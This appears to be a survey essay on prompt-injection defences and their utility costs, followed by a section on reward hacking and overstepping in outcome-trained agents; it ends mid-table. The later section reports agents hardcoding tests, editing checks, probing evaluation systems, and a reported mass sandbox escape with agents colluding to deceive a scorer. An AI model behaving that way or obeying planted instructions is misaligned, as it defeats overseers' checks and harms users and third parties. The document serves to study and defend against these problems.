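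In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) measured how well models respect the user's request. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that invited the user's assistant to reply. One email in each pair also claimed that someone had already authorised the reply. When the user had asked for replies, Llama 3.3 70B sent them more than 97% of the time, as it should. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied about half the time, whether or not the email claimed authorisation. Two detectors that read only the emails did about as well as guessing at telling the false claims from the neutral versions.

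### Measuring whether a model separates instructions from data

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev and colleagues offer a formal definition. They describe a model as a function g(s, d), where s is the instruction and d is the data. Its output is a probability distribution over possible texts. They then take a probe x, a short text that reads like an instruction, and add it to either s or d. The separation score is

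sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

Here, + joins two texts, D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that joins its two inputs receives the same text in both cases, so its score is zero. A model that follows the probe only when it appears in its instructions gets a high score.

Nobody can compare all the texts a real model might write, so the test uses probes whose answers are easy to detect. In one example, the task is to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is to say what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" almost never appears unless the model answers the probe, so its appearance counts as an answer. Zverev and colleagues test each probe both among the instructions and in the data. Utility is the share of all probes that the model answers when they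 are among the instructions. Separation is the share of those answered probes that the model doesn't answer when they are in the data.

They ran 9,160 such tests on nine models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives averages for the seven open models and separate results for GPT-4.

| Model and method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, no safeguard | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Open models, prompt explaining what is data | 52.6% | 62.3% |
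| Open models, trained to separate | 95.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, no safeguard | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt explaining what is data | 95.3% | 96.6% |

Training the open models to separate instructions from data reduced their utility by 18 points on average, but the effect varied widely. Utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5% for Llama 2 7B and from 86.9% to 77.4% for Starling 7B, but rose from 46.7% to 64.7% for Gemma 7B. All three ended with separation above 93%. GPT-4 improved on both measures with only a better prompt, though Zverev and colleagues warn that it may have had an advantage because it was used to help write the test. These results show that improving separation does not have to reduce utility.

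The utility measure is also narrow. It records whether a model answers an extra question in its instructions, so a model can lose points by learning to ignore such questions everywhere. The separation score has a different weakness, which is that a model that leaves the sentence about crows out of its analysis gets the same credit as one that analyses it with the rest of the paragraph.

### Obeying, processing or leaving out

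This difference matters whenever the user needs the whole text. A translator should translate the sentence "Please reply by Friday" without obeying it or leaving it out. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which translating, obeying and omitting produce different outputs.

In one example, a user asks a model to list the universities named in a document. The document mentions two, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has treated the question as an instruction. A model that lists Stanford with the other two has treated it as part of the document. A model that lists only the original two has ignored the inserted text and left out a name the user asked for.

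Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting. SecAlign is a defence that trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow a planted one. The main test has 1,168 examples of listing, counting, translating and editing. Security is the share of outputs in which the model doesn't answer the question inserted in the text, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't omit the question.

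| Model | Security | Fidelity | Processed as content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 74.0% | 83.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with the most reasoning | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

Hermon and colleagues conclude that no combination achieves both high security and high fidelity. SecAlign raised Llama's security by about 51 points and lowered its fidelity by about 25. These figures may overstate the trade-off, because the fidelity score penalises only omissions. In more than a third of cases, the original Llama abandoned the user's task and just answered the inserted question, and the score doesn't penalise this. The last column shows how often each model handled the text as content, and SecAlign raised that share by 13 points.

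SecAlign still has a drawback, which is that it makes Llama more likely to leave out the inserted text. Llama did so in 29% of cases with SecAlign, compared with 3.5% without it. When the original model had answered the inserted question, the model with SecAlign processed the question correctly in 55% of cases and left it out in 43%.

With the most reasoning, GPT-5.4 gained 21 points of security and lost no fidelity, though it used more computation. Across the models with adjustable reasoning, the high setting raised security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by 0.9 points.

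### The same test with agents

Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 tool-use scenarios from an earlier test of prompt injection. The user asked the agent to do a task such as copying a paragraph exactly, extracting a filename or writing a calendar entry, and the inserted text appeared in the result of a tool the agent used for that task. The agent executed the inserted text if it called the tool the attacker wanted. To detect omissions, the researchers checked the agent's final answer or the text it passed to its next tool.

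| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 94.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 98.0% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B without SecAlign | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without SecAlign | 73.4% | 40.9% |

The first five rows all have security of 94% to 100%, so they would score about the same on a test that counted only successful attacks. Their fidelity ranges from 31.7% to 72.6%. The unprotected Llama models also had low fidelity, so the defence doesn't explain most of that gap. A better estimate of its effect comes from comparing each Llama model with its protected version, where fidelity was 3.6 points lower for the smaller model and 12.3 points lower for the larger. The three commercial models scored higher than both unprotected Llama models on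 security and fidelity.

Omissions are also worse when the agent doesn't disclose them, because a user who knows that text is missing can ask for it, and may be glad that the agent flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the inserted text in 118 scenarios and always indicated that it had. Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign left it out in 172, and in 122 of those gave no sign that anything was missing.

Much of the usefulness lost with SecAlign seems to be due to how its developers trained it. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, ranking processing the inserted text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above executing it. They used listing, counting and translation examples, then tested the model on editing, which it hadn't practised. The share of inserted text that it processed correctly rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share it executed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. This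 is strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between usefulness and security, although it covers only one small model and attacks that didn't adapt to the defence.

When a system remains unsure, the right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let α be the probability that a passage is unsafe to process, C_sec the cost of processing an unsafe passage, and C_fid the cost of dropping a genuine one. If keeping or dropping the passage are the only options, dropping it is better when

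α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

For a payment agent, keeping an unsafe passage might do 99 times as much harm as dropping a safe one, so the agent should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. For a program that can only translate, dropping a safe passage might do nine times as much harm as keeping an unsafe one, so the program should drop a passage only if that chance is above 90%. A system can often avoid this choice by keeping the text but preventing it from triggering actions, or by asking the user.

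### Could models learn whom to obey, as staff do?

The opposing view is that prompt injection is a problem of authority, which organisations already manage with human staff. An office assistant often reads instructions from other people and knows that a stranger's letter can't authorise a payment. If models can also learn to tell who has authority, they can be useful without obeying everyone.

Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results support this view. In one experiment with no attacker, a colleague's email contained a request the user had authorised and another, to write to an outsider, that the user hadn't. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, neither model wrote to the outsider, and both still did the authorised work. The older GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider less often with this instruction,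 falling from 65% of cases to 12%.

In another experiment, the user let a sender request one kind of action, and the sender then asked for something else. Models complied less often when they had already seen legitimate requests, and they carried out permitted requests about as often as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with the unpermitted requests fell from 29.9% to 7.0%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, and each still complied about a quarter of the time.

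Developers can also change the architecture. ASIDE, proposed by Zverev and colleagues, applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token the software has labelled as data, so "delete" in an email has a different embedding from "delete" in an instruction. This raised separation by 12 to 44 points with little change in utility for most models. In tests by Hermon and colleagues, however, models with ASIDE omitted inserted text more often than ordinary versions did and processed it correctly less often. ASIDE also requires the software to label data in advance. A mail program can easily label every email as data, but that label doesn't show which steps in an email the user wants the agent to follow.

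Training can address that problem directly. When Dhouib and colleagues included legitimate guidance from tools in their training scenarios, their model resisted nearly all of the test's attacks, and its utility on tasks without attacks fell by one point.

A model that knows exactly whose instructions to follow can still lack the facts it needs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the agent can't check, a true claim and a false one look identical, so it must pay with the same probability, a, in both cases. It then pays a share a of the fraudulent requests and refuses a share 1 − a of the genuine ones, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

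This argument also applies to a human clerk with the same email and no telephone. It doesn't depend on tokens or embeddings, and better training can't remove the limit. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that can look up the approval in the company's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how often claims will be impossible to check, but they expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

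If a company replaces a hundred clerks with copies of one model, an email that deceives one copy may deceive most of the others, which is another weakness in the comparison with staff. Emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian developed to mislead Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misled three models from OpenAI and Google in 63% to 93% of cases. Checking approvals against company records would protect all the copies at once, but the agent would have to wait, or return the work to a person, whenever the records did not contain the answer.

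## What defences against prompt injection cost

The four main defences against prompt injection are filtering the text an agent reads, training the model to ignore planted instructions, locking the agent's plan before it reads anything from outside, and taking away some of the agent's powers. Any of these can block legitimate work as well as attacks, and the share of work lost in tests ranges from almost none to all of it.

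Most of the measurements come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo pairs tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging applications with attackers' goals, giving 949 test cases. AgentDyn, the test by Li and colleagues that requires agents to follow helpful instructions, has 560. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Its malicious instructions also appear only where an attacker could realistically put them, such as in an advertisement on a web page, rather than in text the owner wrote.

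Besides clean utility and attack success rate, both benchmarks report utility under attack, the share of the user's tasks the agent completes when someone has planted an instruction. A defence can lower clean utility and still raise utility under attack, because an agent that obeys an attacker often leaves the user's task unfinished. The usual attack in these tests is a fixed template that presents the planted instruction as an important message the agent must deal with first.

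### Filtering the text

The simplest filters are detectors, small models that classify incoming text as safe or suspicious. PIGuard and a detector from the company ProtectAI were the two that confused AgentDyn's helpful instructions with planted ones. PIGuard cut GPT-4o's clean utility on AgentDyn from 53.3% to 10.0%, and ProtectAI's detector cut it to zero. Another detector, PromptGuard 2, did not reduce clean utility, but it cut utility under attack from 55.5% to 20.8%. When PromptGuard 2 detects an attack, it discards the whole tool result, including the information the user needed. It also missed many attacks, so 27.2% still succeeded, compared with 37.8% without it.

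A filter can instead cut out the planted text and pass on the rest. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter like this, the Sanitizer, which rewrites each tool result without the suspicious instructions. They also tested the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private data from the agent's tool calls so that an attacker has less to steal. Both filters are language models that know the user's task. These are the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

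| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer lowered clean utility by another 15.7 points and prevented no further attacks, since the Sanitizer had already stopped all of them.

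Whether the Sanitizer is worth using depends on how common attacks are. With it, an agent completes 8.9 fewer tasks per hundred when there is no attack and 19.1 more when there is one. If only completed tasks count, it is worth using when more than about 32% of tasks contain an attack, which is far more than most users are likely to meet. Its main benefit, though, is the harm it prevents. If one task in a hundred contains an attack, the Sanitizer is worth using when a successful attack does at least 15 times as much harm as a completed task does good. If one in a thousand does, the harm must be about 150 times as great. An attack on an agent that can empty a bank account could easily do that much harm, but an attack on one that only summarises newsletters may not.

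Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, report a much smaller loss of utility. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy incoming text word for word, leaving out only the planted instructions. Early versions sometimes made up an ending for a text they had cut, so the researchers added training examples that stop abruptly. Averaged over several benchmarks, the filter lowered attack success from over 40% to about 2% and reduced utility by about 1%. The attacks all used written templates, some of which differed from those in training. Wang and colleagues left out attacks in which a program searches for the most effective wording.

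That 1% probably understates the loss in open-ended work. The filter is instructed to remove commands and requests that don't support the user's task, and AgentDojo, which supplied half of the utility measure, would rarely reveal when this removes something the agent needs. A login prompt at a checkout is a harder case, because the user asked for shoes and didn't mention logging in. DataFilter and the Sanitizer both predate AgentDyn, so neither paper includes results on it.

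### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Training-based defences leave the text intact and change how the model responds to it. Dhouib and colleagues compared their method, RAISED, with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, the training that made Llama more likely to leave out inserted text. Both methods started from Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model.

| Benchmark | Version | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
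|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Original | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | Original | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn | SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

The two methods give almost the same protection. SecAlign++ loses 16 points of clean utility on AgentDyn, and RAISED loses less than two.

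RAISED starts by having the original model invent practice tasks, many of which can be finished only by acting on guidance in a tool result. The model solves each task with no attack present. It then writes instructions to plant in the tool results. A copy of the model trains on these solutions, and at each token the training minimises

D(q ‖ p)

Here q is the original model's probability distribution over the next token when it reads the clean text, and p is the copy's distribution when it reads either that text or a version with a planted instruction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they are the same. The copy therefore learns to act as if the planted instruction were absent. Training does not discourage it from following useful guidance, because the original model followed that guidance too.

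Dhouib and colleagues also varied the training data and the method separately. With one existing dataset, clean utility on AgentDyn was 17.5% after training the model to imitate the recorded answers, 48.6% with SecAlign's method and 55.5% with RAISED's. Attack success was between 1.5% and 2.3% each time. With the self-written practice tasks, RAISED's clean utility rose to 60.0%, but only to 56.7% when the tasks no longer focused on useful guidance. Clean utility therefore fell by 2 to 44 points for roughly the same protection, depending on the data and the method. This is strong evidence that much of the usefulness lost in this kind of training comes from how developers do it, at least when the attacks are fixed.

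Some of the damage from defensive training doesn't appear in tests of agents. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the length of SecAlign++ training for Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, and the share of AgentDyn tasks the model completed when not under attack stayed at 22.2%. But its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

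*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it matched the original model when given one question at a time. When the prompt began with five worked examples, it scored 16.1% and the original scored 56.3%. The SecAlign version often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

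The simplest defences change only the prompt, and they work much better on some models than on others. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. It didn't help on Gemma, where attack success on AgentDojo was 43.9% with spotlighting and 39.5% without it. Qwen3.8-27B was already harder to mislead, with attack success of 5.8% on AgentDojo and 4.2% on AgentDyn. Spotlighting lowered these rates to 0.9% and 0.5%, while clean utility rose from 88.7% to 89.7% on AgentDojo and from 66.7% to 73.3% on AgentDyn. The AgentDyn gain is four tasks out of 60 in a single run, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. Another prompt change, repeating the user's request after each tool result, cut Gemma's score from 57% to 33% on a test of conversations with several requests.

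### Gating attention, and attackers who adapt

Dhouib and colleagues claim robustness only against fixed attacks. They also tried an attack that adapts to the defended model. It made no progress in most of their settings, but they don't count that failure as evidence of safety.

Shilov and colleagues tested their own defence against adaptive attacks. It changes the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If a head gives token j a score of sⱼ, its influence is normally proportional to e^sⱼ. The defence adds a gate g, which makes the influence proportional to

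σ(g) × e^sⱼ

where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the token came from a trusted source. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an email. With σ(g) at 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request would receive 91% of it. Each head has its own gates, so some heads can still read the email closely. Training adjusts only these gates, 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters.

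| Llama 3.3 70B, original → with gates | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% → 58.5% | 36.2% → 52.4% | 23.1% → 0.9% |
| WASP, a test of web browsing | 66.5% → 62.2% | 62.4% → 81.4% | 7.6% → 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% → 18.3% | 30.9% → 18.4% | 18.5% → 1.4% |

The gates improved all three measures on AgentDojo but nearly halved clean utility on AgentDyn. Utility fell because the software labelled every tool result as untrusted, and AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to act on some of them. Shilov and colleagues say this strict separation suits text that the user wants the model only to read. On the same model, SecAlign raised clean utility on AgentDyn to 41.7%, with attack success at 5.4%.

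The gates also made a model worse at warning the user. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was asked to summarise emails and flag planted instructions. It flagged 11.0% of the planted instructions without the gates and 3.1% with them.

For the adaptive attacks, Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker model to reword planted instructions, rewarding it whenever the target followed them. They took the attack goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of single tool calls. The fixed attack had never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, with or without a defence. The strongest trained attacker succeeded in 97% of cases against the original model, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. For Llama, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. Against OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 36% with the adaptive one.

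A low attack success rate under a fixed template is therefore weak evidence of security, and most of the results for filters and training are of this kind. The gates are not a complete defence either. Shilov and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the model's internal computations. It reached a 50% success rate against the gates, though this took about three times as much computing power as it did against SecAlign or the original model.

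Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, collected cases in which small models obeyed planted instructions, had a stronger model explain each mistake, and trained the small models on the explanations. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 7.6% to 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. After this training, an adaptive attack succeeded in under 20% of cases, compared with over 60% for a SecAlign model. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that the leading defences they tested could not combine high utility with resistance to adaptive attacks.

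### Planning before reading

Another approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model and to use ordinary software to limit the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced the best-known example, CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of yesterday's meeting to Dana, whose address is in the minutes.

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but none of the documents, writes a short program. The program finds the minutes, extracts Dana's address and sends the file to it.
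2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires reading text, such as extracting the address, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model returns a value but can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies. A policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that an outsider could have written.

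An instruction in the minutes to delete all files has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the documents cannot add one. An attacker might still replace Dana's address with another, which the policies are meant to catch.

In a revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent defended by CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The published results for GPT-4o, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues reprint, are lower. With CaMeL, GPT-4o solved 53.6% of tasks without attacks and 54.5% under attack, and no attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that undefended GPT-4o solved 83.0% of tasks without attacks, but they tested it on a version of AgentDojo that they had corrected, so the loss of 29 points is approximate.

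The privileged model has to write the whole program before anyone knows what the documents contain. This works for nearly all of AgentDojo's tasks but for none of AgentDyn's. Li and colleagues used AgentDyn to test CaMeL and three other designs that limit an agent's actions. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Design | What it restricts | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.3% | 37.8% |
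| Tool Filter | The tools the agent may use, chosen at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Access to tools, under rules that it updates during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Departures from an initial plan, which a validator can allow | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Everything outside the initial program | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, so the absence of successful attacks does not count in its favour. Tool Filter often removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but that the agent later needed. Progent can change its rules, but with more than 30 tools its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT did best of the four, keeping over half of the original utility and stopping nearly all the attacks.

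Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This puts these designs at a disadvantage, because in a real product a quick question to the user might let them complete many of the tasks they failed. The results also cover only open-ended tasks. If half of a person's requests were like AgentDojo's and half like AgentDyn's, CaMeL with GPT-4o would complete about 27% of them and an undefended agent about 68%. The gap would be much smaller for someone who only asks for routine transfers.

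### A stricter rule for small models

CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT rely on a model to write the program, rules or plan that the software enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested whether small models can do this by running AgentDojo on 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters.

In their own design, CapLite, a model proposes actions and fixed code decides whether to allow them. Before seeing anything but the user's request, the model lists every action that would change something, such as a payment or a message. It can then look things up, but it can't add to the list. Before each action, the code checks that the request contains every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address.

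If a user asks to send Anna $50, CapLite can do it, and no email can change the recipient or the amount. But if the user asks to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to ask, because the amount isn't in the request. The rule therefore excludes some of the delegation that Ma and colleagues consider typical.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
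|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard, which fixes a graph of tool calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Each defence in the table, down to DRIFT, stops more attacks and completes fewer tasks than the one above it. CapLite continues the pattern, but CaMeL breaks it by doing worse than CapLite on every measure. Part of CaMeL's loss on these models is unrelated to security, because small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, in up to 68% of cases for one model, and repeated repairs used many tokens.

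CapLite's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is, because the code applies the same check whatever the model has read. Xu and colleagues also tried two attacks designed against CapLite. In one, the attacker told the agent to fetch a web address belonging to the attacker, and in the other, the attacker planted a record that matched the user's description of the right one. Neither succeeded in any of 272 attempts. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and their targets, but not everything it writes. Planted text can still change a date, the body of a message or the agent's answer to the user. The attack count excludes attacks that aimed only to put a sentence into the final answer, which CapLite doesn't try to prevent.

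CapLite lost 31 points of clean utility, only partly because of its security check. On eight of the models, removing the check raised clean utility by 5.6 points and let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. About a tenth of the failures on clean tasks came from requests for confirmation, which the experiment never answered, so some of these tasks would succeed in practice. In 43% of the failures, the initial list lacked an action that the task needed.

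Poor planning by small models, which Xu and colleagues blame for most of the gap, can't be the whole explanation, because some of the most capable models lost the most. Qwen3.5-9B completed 84.4% of attacked tasks without a defence and 33.2% with CapLite, so it is evidently competent at the tasks when it can decide step by step. Listing every action before reading anything is probably a harder way to work, and the list can't include instructions such as "do this for each invoice" or "if the room is full, book another". When Xu and colleagues relaxed that restriction by letting the model add actions after reading, clean utility rose by only 2.1 points, and 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

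### Taking powers away

Companies can also protect users by limiting what an agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Text planted in the untrusted content can make an agent with all three abilities steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents that theft, but the agent can no longer do tasks that require it.

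Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting files or buying something.

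Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an assistant that summarises unread mail from various senders, searches the existing inbox for context, and sends replies. This assistant has all three properties, so under the rule it must give up something.

| Property removed | What the mail assistant loses |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Summaries of mail from anyone the user hasn't approved |
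| Private data | Earlier correspondence, and so most of the context for a reply |
| Changing things or communicating | Sending replies; at most it can write drafts for the user to send |

Most people would probably lose the least with the last option, since they keep the summaries and drafts. But an agent meant to answer routine mail overnight could no longer do its job. Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, a set of notes on the rule, says that an agent that needs all three properties must have human approval. The user then keeps every function but has to be available, and approving 50 short replies a day may take nearly as long as writing them.

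Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "safe", which overstates the protection. An agent that has no access to private data but reads strangers' comments and can post publicly could still publish whatever an attacker planted in them. Meta words the rule itself more carefully, claiming only that it avoids the most serious consequences.

OpenAI offers a restriction of this kind as an option in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, announced on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). It is meant to stop planted instructions from sending a user's data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached content, so no live request leaves the company's network, and that some features are unavailable. Two of these, according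 to Gend's business guide *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*, are Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, and Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many sources.

A user in Lockdown Mode can still ask about a company's history but can't rely on ChatGPT for its current share price or have it book a train. The mode blocks the route out for stolen data but doesn't make the model harder to mislead, so a planted instruction in a cached page may still distort the answer. OpenAI says that most users don't need the mode. Users who leave it off keep live browsing and the agent features, along with the risk of data theft that it would remove.

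## How training for results produces cheating and overstepping

Restrictions such as Lockdown Mode protect users from attackers, but an agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. This happens partly because of reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which software tests the result of each attempt and training reinforces whatever passed. Nobody has to write a model solution or read the attempts, so developers can train on huge numbers of tasks. But because the software tests only the result, training rewards any attempt that passes, however it reached that result.

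### What a passing test rewards

Suppose a model has to write a function that calculates postage from a parcel's weight and destination, and three tests each check the price for one parcel. Six of the model's eight attempts fail. In the seventh, the model fails at first, reads the error message, and corrects the formula, which had mixed up grams and kilograms. In the eighth, it abandons the formula and writes three special cases, one for each parcel in the tests. That function gives the right price for those three parcels and the wrong price for almost any other.

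If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Both passing attempts score 0.75 above that, so training strengthens them equally. By rewarding the corrected formula, training teaches the model to read errors and keep trying, which is the persistence that makes an agent worth paying for. The model also learns reward hacking from being rewarded for the special cases, because they earn a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully, or models may settle on unintended solutions.

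The formula that Che and colleagues used for abstention also shows which habit wins. Let p be the probability that the model takes the shortcut, s the share of shortcut attempts that pass, and h the share of honest attempts that pass. Without the anchor that holds the model near its starting point, training changes the model's tendency to take the shortcut at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p) × (s − h)

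If shortcuts pass 95% of the time and honest attempts 30%, training favours the shortcut, but it would favour honest work if honest attempts passed 99% of the time. Training therefore favours cheating most on tasks that are too hard for the model or that have faulty tests. As with abstention, the first factor is tiny when a habit is very rare or nearly universal, so a rare habit spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

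Developers can reduce s without reducing the reward for persistence, for example by also testing the function on parcels the model hasn't seen. In this simple case, the link between usefulness and failure comes from the scoring, so a better test removes it. In practice, though, no test covers everything people want from a large piece of software.

### From persistence to overstepping

An agent oversteps when it does something its user or developer hasn't authorised. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and can't open a settings file because it lacks permission. In training, the right response to an error message was usually to try another way, and stopping to ask earned no reward because nobody was there to answer. An agent trained this way may search other folders for an administrator's password. It is as persistent as it was with the postage formula, but the obstacle is now a limit on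 its authority instead of a bug.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an extreme case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following set rules. AISI had accidentally made one test impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

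*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

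Most complaints from ordinary users are milder. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier, which could give a report several labels, labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 6.0% as reward hacking. It rated 3.4% as severe and about 79% as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so the collection can't show how often agents overstep. But it suggests that users notice an agent doing too much far more often than they notice a faked test.

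### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because an agent that passes the tests may have done the task properly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by making tasks that a program can't pass if it does what the written task says. They took short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software from SWE-bench, then changed the tests to contradict the written task. In one version they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and in the other they added a test that conflicts with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written task, to stop if the tests were flawed, and not to edit the tests. An agent can therefore pass only by cheating, so the ideal score is zero.

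GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On the short problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others obeyed the ban on editing and passed by other means. GPT-5 once created a type of value that counts as equal to any string, so a test could compare it with two different strings and pass both times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a program that counted how many times the test called it and changed its answer on the second call.

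Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' working conditions. The cheating figures in this table come from tasks with conflicting tests, and the last column covers the original, solvable versions.

| Change | Cheating | Performance on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to almost zero | Falls |
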